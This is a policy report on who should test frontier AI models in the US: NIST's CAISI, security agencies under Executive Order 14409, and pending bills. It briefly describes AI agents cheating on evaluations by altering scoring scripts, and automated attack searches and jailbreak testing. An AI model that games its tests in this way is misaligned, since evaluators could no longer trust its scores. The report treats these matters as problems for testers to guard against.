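# Government standards bodies and the testing of AI models: who should do it, with what resources and by what methods

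## What standards bodies do, and how AI testing came to them

A national standards body is a public institute that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Most of its work concerns quantities such as mass, time and the purity of chemicals. Governments have begun to ask these institutes to write tests for artificial intelligence (AI) models and, in some cases, to test the models themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has the fullest record of this work.

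It is unsettled who should do this work. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified process to benchmark what AI models can do in cyber operations. A month later the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), advised members of Congress that the order did not make clear the "scope of resources" for developing such a process or which organisations should have which role in it. The order relies on existing appropriations, and this part of it names NIST only as a body to consult.

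### What NIST does

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Many of its products and services give others standards to check their measurements against. A laboratory can send in an instrument for calibration, or buy a reference material, which is a sample with certified properties, to check that its own equipment measures correctly. NIST also publishes reference data, keeps official time and writes guidance, of which its frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy are the best known.

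NIST cannot license a product, fine a company or order a recall, and its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to Congress from 2023, Elham Tabassi linked this non-regulatory status to NIST's partnerships with industry, which include open drafting, workshops, comment periods and a working group on generative AI that about 1,000 people joined. A company will more readily show its product's flaws to a laboratory that has no power to punish it, but it can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service observed that NIST's early agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every leading developer.

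A small centre inside NIST tests AI models. It has changed its name twice, and this report uses its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for every period.

### Four separate jobs

To say that NIST should "test AI" can mean any of four things, and different bodies can do each of them.

Writing a test method means specifying what to measure, on what material and under what conditions, and how to report the result, so that two laboratories testing the same product get comparable figures. CAISI's draft guidance on automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, is an example. Running a test means applying a method to a particular product to get a figure.

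In accreditation, an authority examines a laboratory or auditor and formally recognises it as competent to carry out stated tests. The authority does not test products itself. NIST also has a programme for this, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. Accreditation has to wait until somebody has written a test method that others accept, because the authority needs something to assess laboratories and auditors against.

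The last job is deciding what to do about a result, such as whether an agency buys the product or a company has to delay a release. Under EO 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 2026 the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Test results can inform such decisions, but somebody with legal authority has to make them, and NIST has no such authority.

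Developing a good test method takes measurement scientists and open comment, while running the test takes computers and access to the model. One can consistently want NIST to do the first and somebody else the second, or the reverse, and much of the dispute over official testing arises because people have different combinations in mind.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Suppose one task is to repair a short computer program that should return the largest number in a list but fails when every number is negative. A script runs the model's repaired program on ten lists that the model has not seen, and awards 1 point if all ten answers are right and 0 otherwise. If the benchmark has 200 tasks of this kind and the model earns 150 points, its score is 150/200, or 75%.

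An evaluation is any structured test of an AI model or system. Running a benchmark is one kind, but an evaluation doesn't need a fixed list of tasks. For example, CAISI has built a system that uses an evolutionary search algorithm to discover attacks on a model and improve them, adapting them to the model under test, and then measures how much effort a successful attack took.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The 75% above describes the model's performance on 200 small programs, but it may not measure "ability to fix software" more generally. The tasks may have leaked into the model's training data, so that the model is recalling repairs it has seen. The model may have found the scoring script and altered it to report ten passes; CAISI has published research on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) that cheat on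 evaluations to score higher. Or the score may be legitimate but still a poor guide to how the model would handle a program a thousand times longer. In that last case, the problem is the claim made from the score rather than the benchmark itself.

### The face recognition tests

NIST has tested a whole industry's products before. It began evaluating automated fingerprint systems in the 1960s, and its Text Retrieval Conference has long supplied shared test collections for search software. A 2010 NIST study, which Tabassi cited, estimated that without that conference Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. NIST was assessing its own work, but the estimate helps explain why it thinks common tests are worth running.

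Face recognition testing is the closest precedent for testing AI models. NIST long called its programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and in 2023 split it into one evaluation for recognising people and another for analysing images. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of the tests. Developers sign an agreement, fit their software to NIST's published interface, encrypt it and send it in. According to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, 296 developers submitted 814 algorithms between 2017 and 2022 to the part of the test in which software judges whether two photographs show the same person.

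*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the next steps. NIST runs the software on a few sample images to confirm that it behaves as it did on the developer's machines. It then times the software, runs the full evaluation, writes the report and publishes it. Everything runs on NIST's own computers. The software may not learn from the images it processes or contact a server. If NIST detects such an attempt, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the reports.

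NIST holds the photographs, many of which come from government files, including police mugshots, visa photographs, applications for immigration benefits and pictures taken at border crossings. It gives developers neither the test images nor any training images. Patrick Grother, who worked on the tests, told Route Fifty in *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that hidden images were the "gold standard" because they reduce "the opportunities to cheat". A developer could still tune its product to the hidden images by submitting many slightly different versions and keeping whichever scored best. NIST therefore accepts one submission from each developer every four months, a limit that its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) still listed in 2025. The tests also include photographs of child exploitation, which developers in most jurisdictions cannot legally possess, so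 a tester with official standing is almost the only option for that material.

The scoring deals with a problem that recurs in other fields. A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and a threshold T separates "same person" from "different people". The algorithm can be wrong in two ways:

- false match rate = different-person pairs scoring T or above ÷ all different-person pairs
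- false non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

Raising the threshold T reduces the false match rate and increases the false non-match rate, so a developer could make either rate look excellent on its own. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that all of them have the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates. For instance, if 30 of 10,000 same-person pairs score below the threshold, the false non-match rate is 0.3%.

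NIST publishes the results for every algorithm that completes the test and reissues the report whenever a new one finishes, so competitors appear side by side. The report gives error rates overall and for particular groups of people and types of image. In a December 2019 study of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images, NIST found that the accuracy of most of them varied across demographic groups. The programme continues, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1* covered a new ranking in March 2026.

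NIST writes the method and runs the test, and others decide how to use the results. Police forces and other agencies use the figures to decide where to deploy the technology, and the defence electronics association AFCEA reported that results on image quality would inform an international standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5. NIST does not need to accredit anyone because it does all the testing itself.

NIST's approach to testing face recognition is attractive, but face recognition is easier to test. The tester already knows whether two photographs show the same person, while there is no comparable answer key for whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Developers also submit their face recognition software as a sealed package that NIST can run on its own machines as often as it likes, and they must accept publication of the results to take part. Frontier AI developers have not agreed to all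 of these terms.

### From risk framework to testing centre

NIST's first AI assignments concerned standards. The agency's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* begins with a February 2019 order for a plan on federal involvement in technical standards. A law that took effect in January 2021 called for the risk framework and guidelines on testing for bias, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added testbeds for AI systems.

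The move towards testing particular models came with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required NIST to write guidelines on generative AI and to make testing environments available. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested a model before its developer released it.

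Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but the institute survived. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the new centre stayed within NIST and kept the task of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

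The administration gave it more to evaluate a month later. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, has more than 90 recommended actions, and over 25 of them name NIST. A slide presentation from NIST (2026) lists the ones that concern testing:

- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- build and maintain evaluations related to national security
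- study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate
- publish guidance so that federal agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves
- convene meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations
- consider turning a NIST programme on deepfakes into a guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark

These tasks include both writing test methods and running tests. They now cover technical questions, such as how well a model can hack, and political ones, such as how closely it agrees with a foreign party line.

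The second renaming was unrelated to testing. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, federal agencies were to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for all AI, while existing legal definitions stayed unchanged for the time being. By the next day NIST's web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. In official documents of this period, "SI" therefore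 means what "AI" meant before the order, not a machine that surpasses human minds.

### CAISI's remit and its neighbour in NIST

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's current remit. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence. It helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and works with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. It also represents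 the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last duty is odd for a measurement body, because it commits the centre to a position on regulation in advance of any measurement.

The remit is almost word for word that of June 2025, apart from the change of "AI" to "SI". The earlier version twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) as CAISI's partner on standards, while the current one refers only to "NIST staff".

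ITL is older than CAISI and its work is broader. One of its divisions runs the face recognition tests, and in 2023 its staff led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI, which produced the risk framework. Its current projects include a series of generative AI evaluations, covering text, images, video, code and deepfakes, and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organisations evaluate their own systems. Broadly, ITL works on how to measure AI systems in general, while CAISI tests what particular frontier models can do. But CAISI also writes general guidance, including AI 800-2, and NIST has the two working together on standards for AI agents.

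They differ more sharply in how they get access to what they test. CAISI depends on memoranda of understanding with frontier developers, which give it privileged access to models before and after release. The memoranda waive the terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the safeguards, and they provide for sharing the results in confidence. CAISI also has research agreements with third-party assessors (organisations that are neither the developer nor the government), such as METR and SecureBio, and some of these agreements let it use private benchmarks.

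CAISI's remit covers only unclassified evaluations, though it chairs a task force on national security testing that includes the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In March 2026 NIST described the centre as "a central hub for model testing" across the government. Less than ten weeks later Trump signed EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which puts the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of the classified benchmark.

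## The case for a civilian government institute that tests models itself

EO 14409 gave the classified benchmark to other agencies, but CAISI still tests frontier models, and supporters in both parties want it to do more. They think one civilian institute should write test methods and use them on the most advanced models, including those not yet released. Security agencies would help with classified material, and others would decide how to act on the results.

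### Why the testers should write the methods

Running a test exposes faults that are hard to foresee when writing it. For example, a model may cheat by altering the scoring script, and only somebody who reads the record of what it did will notice. People who run tests every week see such faults and can change the method.

CAISI already both tests models and writes guidance on how to test them. NIST's list of the centre's news includes assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, guidance on the statistics of evaluations, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The argument for doing both has limits, though, because a body that runs its own test may be slow to notice that the test measures the wrong thing and has some reason not to check.

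Supporters also want models to be tested by people whom no developer pays. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants a new independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models. But a company that hires its own assessor can replace that assessor after a bad report. It cannot cut a government scientist's pay, although it can stop sending that scientist its models.

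A government institute that is independent of AI companies can still be subject to political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over as head of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The episode also points to a difficulty in hiring, since the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for a company that makes them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, for example, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

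The rest of the case depends on access to unreleased models, which a tester can get only with the developer's help or a legal power to demand it. CAISI relies on developers' help, and its supporters think developers are willing to help because it lacks legal powers.

### What developers have agreed to

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Both are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to major new models and work with the companies on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

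On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the agreements provided for evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" under updated memoranda.

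By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break this figure down by company or by stage, and the agreements also cover work after release. The figure therefore doesn't show how often CAISI gets a model early enough for its findings to affect the launch.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. These versions are a better guide than the public ones to what an attacker could do after finding a way round the safeguards. Suppose a tester sets 50 hacking tasks. The public version of a model refuses 40 and completes 5 of the remaining 10, so it scores 10%. A version without safeguards attempts all 50 and completes 30, so it scores 60%. The tester still needs the public version to measure how hard the safeguards are to get round.

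The May agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. This is broader than CAISI's formal remit, under which it leads only unclassified evaluations. A developer could therefore deal with one civilian office and still have security specialists examine its model.

The two announcements omit several things. NIST did not define a "major" model or say how many days before release a developer must hand one over. A team with three days to test a model will learn much less than one with a month, and a company is most likely to be in a hurry in the weeks before a launch. Neither announcement commits a developer to wait for the results or to fix what the testers find, and the 2026 announcement refers only to "voluntary product improvements". NIST also did not explain what happens if a company withdraws. Meta, which trains large models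 of its own, appears in neither announcement.

Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the same month that CAISI signed them, and that the department gave no reason.

### Testing for federal buyers

CAISI has a different kind of agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt generative AI. In March 2026, CAISI and GSA signed a memorandum under which CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies evaluate the models on the platform.

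CAISI mostly contributes methods. GSA expects it to provide tools and advice on evaluating advanced models, choosing benchmarks and interpreting the scores. The two will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own purposes. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also lists tools for measuring how a system performs after an agency starts using it.

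The plan includes testing models in real federal work. This is sensible because a model's score on a public coding benchmark is a poor guide to whether it can summarise a benefits claim without leaving out a crucial fact. An agency that handles such claims is better placed than CAISI to write test tasks based on them, but CAISI knows more about how many tasks the agency needs and how to score them.

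Government purchasing could give CAISI's methods some practical influence without giving CAISI new powers, because an agency can turn down a product that tests badly without needing a regulation. NIST's face recognition tests matter to developers in much the same way, since police forces and other buyers read the results. However, neither GSA nor NIST required a good result for getting onto USAi, and agencies are free to ignore the checklists. Government buyers are also unlikely to care much about the main risks that frontier testing covers, since a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon might still be very good at summarising claims.

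### Three bills to make the centre permanent

No statute establishes CAISI. One administration set it up, the next renamed it and changed its priorities, and a future commerce secretary could change it again or close it. Three bills introduced in 2026, all with sponsors from both parties, would write it into law. They would keep the centre inside NIST and give it no new enforcement powers.

The broadest is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which Todd Young, a Republican, introduced in February with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and two others. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Seventeen functions follow. The ones closest to testing are:

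- assessing AI systems, using information that is public or that somebody has volunteered
- supporting red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- cataloguing the metrics that industry and academia already use, and testing how well they work
- producing resources so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations
- examining safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats

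Other functions have little to do with measurement. The centre would list occupations that should have priority for AI training and look into how the government could use AI against fraud. A small office with seventeen functions may perform several of them badly.

The same bill would have NIST and the Energy Department set up a joint programme of testbeds, which are facilities for controlled and repeatable tests. These could use the national laboratories' computers and, where necessary, classified facilities. The tests would prioritise security weaknesses, including those related to autonomous hacking. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. Senator Todd Young's office (2026) published a statement supporting the bill from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He argued that there is no point in the United States leading in AI if people cannot trust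 its models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) (H.R. 8516) describes a centre more like a traditional NIST laboratory. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in April as a package of more than 20 proposals. The centre's first purpose would be to advance "measurement science" for the reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety of AI. It could benchmark what AI systems can do over time, develop methods for testing them, and support other agencies and international standards work. The NIST director would lead the centre or appoint someone else to lead it. Staff and outsiders could report breaches of scientific integrity confidentially and anonymously, which could be useful because the centre's findings may displease both companies and the White House.

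Obernolte's other bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), comes closest to describing a testing agency. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the committee's vote in June, would have the centre evaluate American and adversary systems and work on defences against attacks such as model tampering and jailbreaks. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations. It would also support NIST's laboratories on standards and then check whether companies were adopting them.

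The text also gives the director a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy, and permission to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The other two bills have no direct equivalent in their lists of the centre's functions. The seat would make it harder to exclude the director from policy discussions, though nobody would have to take the director's advice.

None of the three has passed either chamber. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists S. 3952 as still in committee, with a corrected reprint as its latest step. H.R. 8516 is also in committee. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House Science Committee and six other committees, each with jurisdiction over part of it.

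H.R. 9363 has gone furthest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced it unanimously on 25 June, after Obernolte offered and withdrew amendments to increase its funding and remove a cap on expert hires. In November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action. Any of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The committee vote suggests that few members object to a permanent CAISI, but finding time to pass a bill seems to be a lower priority.

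### Whether the institute belongs in NIST

Supporters of a civilian testing institute disagree about where to put it. Inside NIST, it would be close to measurement scientists and would inherit NIST's reputation as a body that doesn't regulate. But NIST is an agency within a department, so the institute's director would be far from the people who make decisions about frontier models.

Sources told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War (formerly Defense) or State. The lawmakers reasoned that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a concern for safety. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War has expertise in military uses, and State in diplomacy.

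A more modest option is to move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would do this and have CAISI license private auditors. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft had little chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats opposed its override of many state AI laws. H.R. 9363 permits the secretary to study moving the centre within Commerce or making it a separate agency there, but the House Science Committee text does not require such a study.

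Moving the centre within Commerce would raise its rank but wouldn't resolve its conflict with the department's mission. Moving it to the Department of War would resolve the conflict, but the centre would lose its civilian character, which is much of what its supporters value. The Department of Energy is the more plausible outside host because it has the secure facilities and large computers that testing needs. S. 3952 would provide some of that benefit by having NIST share testbeds with Energy while CAISI stays where it is.

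The United Kingdom chose differently from the start, placing its AI testers outside its measurement institute. UK AISI is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute and NIST's nearest equivalent, is a separate body under the same ministry.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to be better connected. Transformer noted that it contributes to regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its work is more visible too. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list multiple vulnerabilities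 that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The choice of host does not explain all of this. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not publicly credit to it, since it shares results with them in confidence. The comparison shows that a testing institute can do well outside a standards body, but not that CAISI would do better if it left one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who wants the United States to be able to do what UK AISI does, talked mainly about knowing what is going on inside American companies.

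Other governments have made their own choices. These are the arrangements with which four of them started in 2024:

| Country | Host of the AI safety institute | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency for IT skills and security | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming; work on standards |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Evaluating AI risks; research on safety technology and policy |
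| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing, safer model design and checking AI-generated content |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | Funding and directing safety research, partly through the National Research Council |

Canada's arrangement is closest to the American one, because its National Research Council is also the country's measurement institute. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have measurement institutes but put frontier testing elsewhere. Housing this testing in a standards body is therefore unusual, though the United States also has an unusually large number of frontier developers.

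### Advice that nobody has to take

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that exists to test such models, was only "peripherally involved" in both decisions.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. But Politico did not name Fall among the officials in the first discussions, who included the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and the under secretary responsible for export controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of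 staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

This account relies heavily on press reports about private meetings, and a test result can influence a decision without any reporter hearing of it. Still, nothing in it suggests that a measurement by CAISI determined the outcome. Critics see this as the weakness of a civilian testing institute, because neither companies nor officials have to listen to its staff, even though they are among the best technical staff in Washington.

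Those are two separate problems, however, and a legal power over companies would solve only the first. Here the government had plenty of power and used it, but the people using it did not have to consult CAISI. A right to be consulted, like the seat H.R. 9363 would give the director, deals with this more directly than a right to fine developers would. UK AISI's influence without regulatory powers suggests the same. CAISI's standing might also improve, since Transformer reported that it would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on.

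A company that ignores CAISI's advice is harder to deal with. The usual argument against giving the institute legal powers over such a company is that it would lose the cooperation its tests depend on. A law can make a company hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers explain how to get the best performance out of the model, or mention a weakness the testers have missed.

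Little direct evidence supports this reply, but legislators appear to believe it. Both House bills would bar government bodies from using information that a developer shares with the centre to regulate that developer. The U.S. Senate bill would restrict a company's confidential material to the company and the centre. The sponsors would have had little reason to include these clauses if they expected developers to cooperate without them.

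Recent events cast some doubt on this reply. As Axios pointed out, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. The negotiations must have begun earlier, but companies may well volunteer more readily when they think the alternative is compulsion. After the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its frontier testing was continuing. Developers seem willing to keep sharing models with one part of a department while another part restricts them, at least for a few weeks.

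Congress could also separate testing from regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte drafted in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write binding rules for large developers. CAISI could then remain a laboratory with no power to punish developers, though they would want to know what it shares with the regulator.

The protective clauses in the House bills are one answer, but they could also limit how the government uses CAISI's findings. Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model and CAISI finds that it can break into power grids. H.R. 9363 would let the director report this to the National Security Council. It would also forbid any federal body to use information "shared with or provided to" the centre by the developer to regulate the developer's related activity. It is unclear from the text whether this covers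 a test result, which CAISI produced itself from a model that the developer provided. On a broad reading, the government could learn of the danger from CAISI but be unable to use that finding to restrict the model.

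## The case for security agencies leading the tests

Some people think security agencies should lead the testing of AI models because they would have to respond if a new model could break into power grids. Few dispute that these agencies should see models early. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models with hacking uses, though he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all" models.

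Leading the tests means writing the tasks, deciding which score counts as dangerous and controlling who sees the results. EO 14409 gives security agencies most of that work for tests of hacking ability.

### Secret threats and secret results

A tester can't judge whether a model makes hacking more dangerous without knowing what hackers can do without it. Suppose a model can carry out in two days an intrusion that takes a good criminal gang a month. If a hostile intelligence service can already do it in two days, the model helps the gang a great deal but the service only a little. CAISI can measure how long the model takes. The NSA, which spies on foreign networks and protects American classified ones, is better placed to estimate how long the gang and the intelligence service take on their own. Tests of nuclear weapons knowledge raise a similar difficulty, because a question that tests for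 secret knowledge may itself be secret.

Publishing results can also help attackers. If a report shows that one model is unusually good at a certain kind of intrusion, attackers learn which model to get and what to use it for. This is most serious for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't take them back. But it is a better reason to withhold details than scores. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI's published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models drew on cybersecurity benchmarks, among others. An overall score of that kind is of little use to an attacker.

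The agencies also have staff with security clearances. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an exercise to test the security of internal networks (Defense One, 2026). In either case, people without clearances could not have run the exercise.

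The claim that the agencies already have the computers is weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had not budgeted enough in past years to build facilities for the latest chips, and that they ran their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks. Secure buildings are useful, but a thorough test of a frontier model may involve thousands of long attempts, which take a lot of recent hardware.

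The agencies are also customers. Three days after EO 14409, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which according to the Congressional Research Service directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own professionals. As future users, the agencies have good reason to look hard for a model's faults, but they also have reason to welcome the hacking ability that the tests are supposed to guard against.

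### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of EO 14409 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models. The Treasury acts directly, the Department of War through the director of the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through the director of CISA, which defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury may have been included because another section of the order puts it in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

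The order has separate lists of officials for building the process and for making determinations under it:

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the framework | Treasury; War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through NIST |
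| Make the determination on "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National cyber director; the president's science and technology assistant; director of CISA; others from War as appropriate |

NIST has a consulting role only in the first task. That role was added late, since the draft that Trump rejected in May left the commerce secretary out of the chain of consultation, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

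The benchmark must assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The departments then set a threshold, and any model above it is a "covered frontier model". The order does not say whether the threshold is a score, a list of abilities or something else. It is also unclear whether the NSA director's "determination" means setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both, though most commentators assume both. The departments share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

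None of the steps so far requires the developer's agreement. In the voluntary part that follows, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also help to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

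The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, and the public release may come later. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump said at the time that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The shorter window also gives the testers less time.

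The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. The disclaimer applies only to "this section", so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls, which rest on a separate power, against Anthropic's models ten days later.

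### The framework of August 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework met its deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting.

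Nolan (2026) combined several of these accounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review. This may mean the NSA decides which models are covered and others examine them, but the accounts do not make this clear.

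Companies are to submit versions as close to launch as possible, so that the government tests more or less what customers will get, but this leaves the developer little time to fix a serious fault. During the review the models stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's employees have limited access. That would be a significant change, because companies often use new models internally for some time before release. Earlier governance proposals have tended to overlook this internal use.

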